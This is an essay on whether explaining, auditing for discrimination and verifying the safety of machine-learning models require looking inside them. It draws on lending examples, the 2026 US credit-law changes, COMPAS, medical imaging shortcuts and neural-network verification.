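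The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary over a range around the case, with some of the reference data outside that range. The possible models must also include ones that behave in either of the chosen ways near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere, which reasonably large neural networks can do. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to linear models, where the attributions recover the weights, or to a rule with three yes/no inputs. It is also a worst-case result, so attributions might be more reliable on real networks.

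The researchers tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each and using 20 test cases. They asked whether attributions could show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because both questions concern the model's behaviour on inputs close to the test case. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

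*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reached a related result from the opposite assumption. It showed that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions if just one group of features is correlated, but that scoring features in groups can work. For the card purchase, one score for "card and address together" could at least show that the combination matters.

Günther and colleagues, in a November 2026 version of their paper, asked what an explanation allows someone to rule out. The person starts with all the models they consider possible that give the observed prediction, then keeps only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the second step rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because the predictions of such a tree on any finite set of other cases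 can change while its SHAP values stay the same. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, as long as their number is finite. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree has a limited depth.

This standard is demanding because it counts only what someone can rule out with certainty. An explanation might still give someone reason to think some behaviours are much less likely, a possibility the researchers leave to future work. But their result shows that the same SHAP values can be more or less informative depending on what else the recipient knows about the model.

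### Can the applicant show that the refusal was wrong?

The refused applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, or may believe they would have repaid the loan and want the lender to reverse the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes these aims by whether the applicant seeks to change a future decision (recourse) or a past one (contestation).

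*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what someone needs to contest a decision. It distinguishes two ways a loan refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards: the applicant would have repaid, or the applicant's features, properly assessed, put the chance of repayment above the lender's threshold.

Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. That seems absurd and may well expose a fault in the model, but the refusal could still be correct. LIME summarises the model's behaviour over a neighbourhood of similar cases. Even if the applicant is right that a larger loan shouldn't help, and LIME fits the model closely enough, this proves only that the model's estimate is wrong somewhere in that neighbourhood. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the lender would have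 little reason to reverse its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for counterfactuals and for anchors, which are short rules that almost always lead to the same decision in nearby cases.

They identify three kinds of evidence that would give it a reason:

- **Conflicting models.** Suppose the lender's training process could equally well have produced any of 100 models, of which 70 refuse this applicant and 30 approve. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so the chance that a model picked at random has made a mistake is at least 30%.
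- **Wrong data.** The applicant shows that the lender recorded a feature incorrectly and that the model would approve the corrected application.
- **Evidence the model never received.** A student accused of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay.

In the running example, the applicant would still be refused after proving that the late payment was someone else's, because high debt without savings also leads to refusal. The applicant could find this out by running the corrected application through the model, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people limited access to test alternative inputs.

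None of this evidence requires reading the model, and a readable model would not by itself settle the applicant's case. Anyone can follow the lending rule, but it doesn't show whether this applicant would have repaid. A Shapley value is an exact function of the model's outputs, so *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes too far when it argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support real contestation because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind a decision. The applicant's larger problem is that even an accurate account of how a lender reached a decision isn't evidence that the decision was wrong.

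### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that reproduces most, but not all, of the black box's behaviour. By that definition, an explanation must be wrong somewhere. She argues that people can't be certain which cases it gets wrong, so they can't fully trust the explanation or, therefore, the black box. She concludes that people should use an interpretable model instead, since one of similar accuracy is usually available.

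The claim about accuracy needs a separate comparison. The rest of the argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the average doesn't identify those people. The errors may also fall where an explanation matters most, such as when the black box is itself mistaken. Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules seldom reproduced their networks' mistakes.

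But many explanations don't claim to imitate the whole model. "You would have got the loan with savings" is true of the lending rule but doesn't replace it. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that only a complete description of a model can be completely faithful to it, so they ask only that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. Rudin also objects that partial explanations can leave out too much to be useful. In one of her examples, the saliency map for why a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for why it shows a transverse flute. Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on what someone uses it for. The sentence about savings is enough for an applicant who is about to inherit money, but not for one who wants to know whether paying off the debt would help.

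Developers often need less from an explanation than applicants do. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. People without expertise in machine learning then used LIME's output to remove misleading words, which improved the classifier considerably. A wrong explanation does little harm here, because the developer can remove a word, retrain and check the result. Despite their negative results, Günther and colleagues also regard explanations as a useful heuristic for debugging.

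Some explanations come with guarantees. If a counterfactual is provably the nearest case with a different decision, every nearer case gets the same decision as the applicant. If a rule such as "late payment and no savings" always leads to refusal, the lender can tell anyone who fits the rule that they will be refused. Günther and colleagues show that both kinds of explanation are informative even for very complex models. Most software doesn't provide these guarantees, because it searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, and accepts rules with a few exceptions.

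Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing any of ten features by up to 5% changes the output by more than 1%. The test would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that isn't there. It assumes a known limit on how quickly the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Yes/no features don't require this limit if someone can check every combination. A computer can check the million or so combinations of twenty features, but sixty features have more than a billion billion.

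Günther and colleagues conjecture that useful explanations of single decisions can exist for everybody only if the model is already simple. This resembles Rudin's conclusion, except that a simple model in their sense need not be readable. Their results also cover functions whose slope changes only gradually, and a developer could in principle train a neural network to meet that condition and tell applicants that it does. The network's gradients would then provide reliable information about nearby cases, even though nobody could interpret its weights.

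## Does testing for discrimination require looking inside the model?

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than another, whatever the intent.

An outcome test compares what happened to each group, so it needs only the model's decisions and a record of who belongs to which group. A treatment test examines which features the model used and why, so it may require access to the model and to the people who built it.

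### A readable rule with unequal results

Suppose a lender approves exactly those applicants who own a home. A hundred people from each of two groups apply:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 75 (69 would repay) | 50 (46 would repay) |
| Renters who always paid on time | 10 (9 would repay) | 40 (37 would repay) |
| Other renters | 15 (6 would repay) | 10 (5 would repay) |

The lender approves 75 people in group 1 and 50 in group 2. Dividing the lower approval rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.67. A common benchmark, taken from US employment law, is four fifths, or 0.8. In lecture slides on algorithmic fairness, Osterrieder treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate.

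The rule is easy to read and never mentions the group. Reading it wouldn't reveal the gap, because the gap depends on which applicants own homes. Anyone with the 200 decisions and the group labels could find the gap, and it would be just as easy to find if the lender had used a neural network.

A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination. The French financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), distinguishes disparity, bias and discrimination, and points out that calling a disparity discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. The groups in the table barely differ in how likely they are to repay (84 people in group 1 would repay and 88 in group 2), so repayment would hardly explain the low ratio. Among those who would repay, the lender approves 82% of group 1 (69 of 84) but 52% of group 2 (46 of 88). Researchers call this gap the equal-opportunity difference. A real lender would have trouble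 calculating it because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Why isn't it enough to delete the protected feature?

The simplest treatment test changes an applicant's protected trait, runs the model again and checks whether the decision changes. The tester needs permission to run the model but not to read it. The home-ownership rule passes automatically because it doesn't use the protected trait as an input. The rule would also pass the logicians' test, which checks whether a protected feature appears in the sufficient reasons for a decision.

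Home ownership is nevertheless a proxy, a feature that gives indirect information about a protected trait. Half of all applicants belong to group 2, but two thirds of the renters do.

A model can also combine proxies. Suppose a feature is present for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. Someone guessing an applicant's group from that feature would be right 70% of the time. If they had several such features, independent of one another within each group, and chose the group that most of them pointed to, they would be right 78% of the time with three features and 84% with five. A model trained on hundreds of features may therefore recover much of the information the lender deleted, even if no single feature looks suspicious.

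Deleting the trait can even hurt the group it was supposed to protect. Suppose the lender knows only whether applicants own or rent, and wants borrowers with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Renters overall repay 76% of the time, so the lender refuses them all. But group 2's renters repay 84% of the time, and group 1's only 60%. If the lender used group membership, it would approve group 2's renters and refuse group 1's, but that would be disparate treatment, so it needs some other way to tell the renters apart.

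### When does looking inside help?

An outcome test can show a gap without showing its source. Here the source is obvious from the rule. With a more complicated model, an auditor could mark every applicant as a homeowner, run the model again and see how much of the gap disappears. This doesn't require looking inside the model, but if features are correlated, some of the altered applicants will have unlikely combinations of them. An auditor should be more careful about relying on the lender's own explanations, since a lender can build a model that produces innocent-looking ones.

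Once the auditor has found the feature, someone has to decide whether using it is justified. Home ownership predicts repayment (92% of the owners would repay, compared with 76% of the renters), so a lender could reasonably say it isn't using the feature as an excuse to discriminate. A feature that widened the gap and predicted nothing would be much harder to defend.

But a justified feature may still have a better substitute. If the lender also approves renters who always paid on time, it approves 85 people in group 1 and 90 in group 2. It makes 50 more loans, the impact ratio rises to 0.94, and 92% of the approved borrowers would repay, the same as before.

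Reading the rule helps here because the lender can see that it should look for better information about renters. If the useful features are already in the data, a computer can do much of the search instead. The lender can train many models that predict about equally well, compare their impact ratios and choose among them. This is one practical use of the Rashomon set, and it works even when nobody can interpret the models.

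### What happened with 20,000 credit applications?

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared readable and unreadable models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Of the borrowers, 15.2% defaulted within twelve months. None of the models received sensitive traits as inputs. The outcome tests concerned a marginalised subgroup defined by ethnic and socioeconomic background.

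| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The readable model was logistic regression, which uses an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum into a probability. It had the same impact ratio as the home-ownership rule, and its equal-opportunity difference was 16.5 percentage points to the subgroup's disadvantage. Being readable and leaving out sensitive traits did not make it fair by these measures. The neural network was more accurate but had a wider gap, which is some support for preferring the simpler model. However, both models had impact ratios well below 0.8.

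The lender could narrow the gap much further by changing how it trained the models. In adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model when those predictions are correct. The resulting model was more accurate than the ordinary logistic regression and gave more equal outcomes across groups. Another method, reweighing, gives some past cases more influence in training, so that group membership and repayment are no longer associated in the weighted data. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011.

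This result covers one lender and one subgroup, and an impact ratio depends on where the lender sets its approval threshold. Still, it clearly shows that a readable model can be unfair. The methods that helped required group labels during training, but no understanding of the network.

### Was COMPAS unfair, secret or complicated?

The best-known dispute over outcome tests concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

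A risk label can be equally reliable for two groups and still be wrongly applied to more people in one of them. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 25 of 100 in another. A tool labels 50 people in the first group high risk, and 30 of them reoffend. It labels 25 in the second, and 15 of them reoffend. The label is right 60% of the time in each group, and the tool catches 60% of each group's reoffenders. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend, or 40%, and only 10 of the 75 in the second, or 13%. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova proved that an imperfect tool can't equalise all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. Looking inside the model wouldn't resolve this, because people have to decide which kind of equality matters more.

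ProPublica could make its comparison without the formula, which Northpointe kept secret. Establishing whether race itself raised a defendant's COMPAS score was harder. ProPublica's statistical analysis suggested that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, but it assumed that the score changed with age in a straight line. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula and found that this assumption seemed to be wrong. Once they allowed for this, COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

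Researchers had to argue about this because the formula was secret, not because it was known to be complicated. Northpointe could have settled much of the argument by publishing it. If a company published the weights of an ordinary neural network, most readers still wouldn't understand how the network produces its results.

### Do explanations help people notice unfairness?

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared models biased through a protected feature with models biased through a proxy for one. Explanations helped participants detect the direct bias but not the indirect bias. The explanations also tended to make participants agree more with the biased model. Telling participants about the model's bias, or about the correlation between the proxy and the protected feature, helped them recognise indirect unfairness.

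Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) found a similar problem in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, where participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies with help from an AI. When the explanation highlighted irrelevant words obviously linked to gender, participants overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they accepted stereotyped mistakes. The explanations did not help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

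The home-ownership example would lead us to expect this. "Refused because you don't own a home" sounds like an ordinary financial reason. To recognise the proxy, a reader has to know how home ownership differs between groups, and an explanation of the model doesn't normally include that.

### How did US credit law change in 2026?

The main federal law against discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral practice disproportionately harmed a protected group. The exception was a practice that met a legitimate business need which the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate impact.

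The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in April 2026, effective 21 July. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), neutral criteria are illegal only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait.

Most of the legal argument concerns the wording of the 1974 Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the employment law covering practices that "otherwise adversely affect" someone. The CFPB finds no such wording in the 1974 Act, which forbids credit discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. It concludes that the old rule rested only on congressional committee reports and that these cannot outweigh the text.

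The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) disputes this reading, arguing that "on the basis of" echoes the language of *Griggs*, the 1971 Supreme Court employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind. It adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the credit law to intentional discrimination. Critics can also cite the Supreme Court's decision to allow disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no effects wording of its own. The CFPB replies that an exemption elsewhere in that section makes sense only if such claims are possible, and that the credit law contains nothing similar.

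The two sides also disagree about what the test does in practice. The CFPB worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race when they set policies, which it believes is contrary to the law's purpose and may be unconstitutional. It also suggests the test could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog that supports the change, predicts that lenders will use advanced models with more confidence.

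Critics answer that intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision, and that training on past data can reproduce earlier discrimination without anyone intending it. The CFPB accepts that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more for it, and that they will lose legal options. It expects these harms to be limited because other laws still apply. The home-ownership example partly supports each side. The old test would have pushed the lender towards the better rule that uses rent payments, but to notice the problem the lender would have had to look at which groups its applicants belonged to.

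### What survives, and what are the courts deciding?

Disparate-impact claims are still available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other loans secured by a home, as lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center explain in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but repealing it would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision confirming that the Act allows these claims. The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business lending. It leaves the duty to send adverse action notices in place.

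Some states also prohibit unjustified disparate impact in lending. Courts and agencies have read the laws of New York and Illinois this way, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of the state's prohibition on the day the federal rule came out. The firm adds that private plaintiffs can still argue that the federal credit law covers disparate impact, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. A lender that operates nationally therefore still has good reason to run outcome tests.

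The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026 to overturn the rule. Two of the plaintiffs are companies that sell fair-lending analysis, and they say they have already lost work because of the change. According to a later post on Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. A second lawsuit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, names the plaintiffs as the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations. The National Consumer Law Center is among the organisations representing them.

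### What must a reviewer know to prove intent?

Different questions about a model call for different evidence:

| Question | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Does the lender approve one group less often? | Decisions and group labels |
| Does the model use the protected trait directly? | A list of inputs, or permission to run altered applications |
| Does a neutral feature act as a proxy? | Applicants' features and group labels |
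| Would a less disparate model predict as well? | Past cases, group labels and the means to train alternatives |
| Did someone choose the feature to disadvantage a group? | Emails, design documents and testimony |

The old effects test depended mainly on the gap in outcomes, the business need and the alternatives. Under the new wording, a reviewer must connect a proxy to someone's intent. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), claims will now require emails and other documents showing intentional bias.

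Statistics may still have a role in proving disparate treatment. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone can't establish it, but the CFPB declined and left the question to the courts. Lenders also asked it to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' demographic traits to check their own decisions, but it did not add that to the rule. Without such estimates, a lender that doesn't record race can't test its outcomes by race.

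A readable model helps with part of the new question. If a developer wrote a rule by hand that penalises a handful of postcodes, and almost everyone in them belongs to one group, the rule might be evidence of what the developer wanted. That inference is much weaker when the rule comes from training, because gradient descent will use any feature that reduces the error, whether or not anyone at the lender has thought about race. If the home-ownership rule had been learned from old loans, a reviewer could read it easily but would still have to ask the lender's staff what they knew about the gap and why they kept the rule.

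## Does showing that a model is safe require looking inside it?

The simplest safety test, like the outcome test for discrimination, needs only a model's results. A developer sets aside some past cases before training, runs the finished model on them and counts the errors. This works well if future cases resemble past ones, but much less well when people start acting on the predictions, the model is used in a new place, or the dangerous cases are too rare to turn up in the test.

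### Why did a hospital project reject its most accurate model?

The pneumonia model that Lipton described came from a mid-1990s US project to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with real patients.

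A third, less accurate system that learned readable rules changed people's minds. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked its doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. As in Lipton's account, the reason was that hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively, usually sending them straight to intensive care.

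Testing on held-out patients can't reveal this mistake, because those patients received the same treatment. Suppose that 5 of every 100 patients with asthma die after intensive care, but 20 would die if they stayed at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is accurate on the old records. If a hospital then sends them home because their predicted risk is low, 15 more of every 100 will die.

The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as removing the feature or retraining without those patients. It rejected the networks because it didn't know what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team inferred that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern because a weaker method had; nobody had looked inside them and found it. Logistic regression had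 also learned the pattern, but the team could simply change its weight on asthma to zero or a positive number.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a more flexible readable model:

score = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. In the original project, neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model recovered most of that advantage.

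It also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but a doctor could delete or redraw the asthma curve. Other curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently entered every normal value as 0.

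These discoveries are good evidence that reading a model can expose faults that accuracy scores miss. They also show that a developer can learn a lot from a readable model without deploying it, since the asthma rule was a warning about the data and therefore about every model trained on them. Rudin describes a similar benefit in predicting electrical grid failures in New York City. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and abandon false assumptions about how the data were generated, which improved the predictions significantly.

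Reading a model's rules also has limits. The asthma rule looked wrong to anyone who knew that asthma is dangerous, but a harmful pattern that sounds medically reasonable could pass the same inspection.

### What happens when an X-ray model changes hospitals?

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested it on new patients from both institutions and on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

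| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The middle rows show that the network was never very good at telling sick from healthy patients within either training institution. This suggests that the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't simply reflect good diagnosis at the training institutions and bad diagnosis elsewhere. The network did well on the combined test largely because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so recognising where an image came from was very useful. A trivial model that ranked patients only by institution had an AUC of 0.861.

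The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital system an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left and right. Those maps describe the second network, so they don't prove that the pneumonia network used the tokens. A network also didn't need the tokens to identify the hospital system, since most regions of an image were enough on their own.

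A controlled experiment gave better evidence about the pneumonia task. The researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both institutions had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those institutions and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two institutions and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana estimates are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but both changes are in the direction one would expect if the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

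The researchers found this shortcut by testing at another hospital and by changing the training data, not by reading the network's 6,963,081 parameters. The case therefore supports better testing at least as much as it supports inspection.

However, testing a model at another hospital would not reveal every shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that treats it. A network might learn to detect the tube instead. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network could do well at every test site and still miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department without one. Testing it on X-rays taken before treatment would reveal the fault, but somebody has to think of that test, and looking at what the model uses is one way to get the idea.

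### Was the air safe during the 2018 wildfires?

During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. Rudin and Carlson (2019) write in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that the model indicated safe pollution levels while people were reporting a layer of ash on their cars. They argue that this could easily have put many people in danger.

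The story shows what can go wrong when people replace a public measurement with a model they can't check. It is weaker evidence that safety requires an interpretable model, because Rudin and Carlson's two-sentence account doesn't identify the cause of the error. The cause could have been poor sensor data, a lack of heavy smoke in the training data or something else. The model was also secret, like COMPAS, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was complicated.

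The obvious way to check such a model is to compare its results with those of trusted instruments, and this doesn't require access to the formula. The EPA later made this comparison for air sensors, publishing corrected sensor readings on a map beside measurements from regulatory-grade monitors. Google then began using the EPA's correction equation in Google Maps.

### Can trials replace understanding?

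The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing for certain why it works. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that patients are better served by an opaque model that trials have shown to be accurate than by a less accurate one that doctors can follow. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

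London also reads the asthma case differently. The model correctly predicts who will die under standard care, and it goes wrong only when someone uses it to predict who would die without that care. He would therefore approve a model only for the specific task it has been tested on. He warns that readable models may even encourage misuse, because readers can mistake a plausible association for a cause.

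I think he is right about what went wrong, but inspection is still needed. The project's doctors realized from reading the rule that they were asking the wrong question. They might also have learned this from a trial in which the model decided whom to admit, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home and died.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A lithium tablet has the same chemistry in Indiana as in New York, while an X-ray file can change with the scanner, the software and the technicians' habits. London's own proposals partly answer this objection. He wants developers to test models on data from varied settings, identify the conditions in which they fail, run prospective trials against standard care and keep checking accuracy after deployment. Testing on data from varied settings would have exposed the weakness in the X-ray network.

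Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion by examining the explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trustworthy or less biased. For example, a heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the network responded to a cloudy patch, the edge of the heart or some texture that means nothing to a doctor. A doctor who sees the expected region highlighted may assume that the network reasoned as a doctor would. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, including at other sites, and caution against requiring explainability.

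Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* supports part of this. It describes a comparison in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities. The maps are therefore poor guides to where the disease is, but a map that misses the disease could still be accurate about the network if the network was using a different part of the image.

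The argument applies mainly to post-hoc explanations, whereas Caruana and colleagues inspected the model itself. Even for post-hoc explanations, the argument is disputed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* contends that approximate explanations can improve users' understanding of how a system behaves and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

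### How much testing would rule out a rare error?

Testing is least informative about rare failures. If a model makes no dangerous errors in n independent test cases, we can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. Showing that fewer than one case in 10,000 goes wrong therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. Aviation's usual target is far stricter, at less than one in a billion flight hours for failures that could destroy a large aircraft. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. The calculation also assumes that future flights will resemble the test flights.

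Reading a model can help here if the model is small. In a short list of rules, a rule about a one-in-a-million patient is as visible as any other. Explanations of single predictions lack this advantage because someone must find the rare patient before asking for one.

### Can we prove that a network never does something?

Formal verification is a third route, which requires access to the network's weights but not an understanding of them. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and a forbidden output. A program then tries to prove that no input in the range produces that output, or to find one that does. A proof covers every input in the range, including those that even a million tests could leave unchecked.

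The two-unit XOR network from the card example is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose that A and B are now sensor readings that can take any value from 0 to 1, and that an output above 1.5 would be dangerous. If both readings are between 0 and 0.4, their sum is between 0 and 0.8, so h₁ is also between 0 and 0.8. The total inside h₂ is between −1 and −0.2, so h₂ is always 0. The output is therefore between 0 and 0.8. This method, called interval bound propagation, bounds the output for infinitely many inputs using a few additions.

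If each reading can instead take any value from 0 to 1, their sum is between 0 and 2, so h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1. Taking the worst case for each unit separately gives an upper bound on the output of 2 − 2×0 = 2. The proof fails even though the network is safe, because the bound combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0. Those values can't occur together, since h₁ is 2 only when both readings are 1, and then h₂ is 1.

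The solution is to split the problem according to whether h₂ is on or off:

- If h₂ is off, A + B is at most 1. The output equals A + B, so it is at most 1.
- If h₂ is on, A + B is at least 1. The output equals 2 − (A + B), so it is again at most 1.

Both cases are safe, which completes the proof. As with reading a network, the difficulty is that each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. Good verifiers avoid checking most cases individually by tightening the bounds and discarding whole groups at once.

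In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed solution: once someone states which units are on, only linear equations and inequalities remain. It is NP-complete because a method that solved it quickly for every network would also solve every other problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

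The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". ReLU units can reproduce the logical operations on 0s and 1s. NOT a is 1 − a, and the OR of three values p, q and r is 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 0 only if all three are 0. Adding the clause values gives the number of clauses that hold. To rule out inputs such as one third, the network can also compute x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x between 0 and 1, which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input satisfies every clause and keeps all these checks at 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

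This result concerns the worst case, and useful networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units and took five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. They proved, for example, that the networks they checked would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed. For another property, Reluplex found an input that violated it.

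Verifiers have since been applied to much larger networks. In 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, introduced tasks on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But difficulty depends on more than size. If the permitted changes to an image are small enough, most units stay on or stay off for all of them, so the verifier has few cases to split. A proof about tiny changes to one photograph is also much weaker than a proof about every approach that another aircraft could make.

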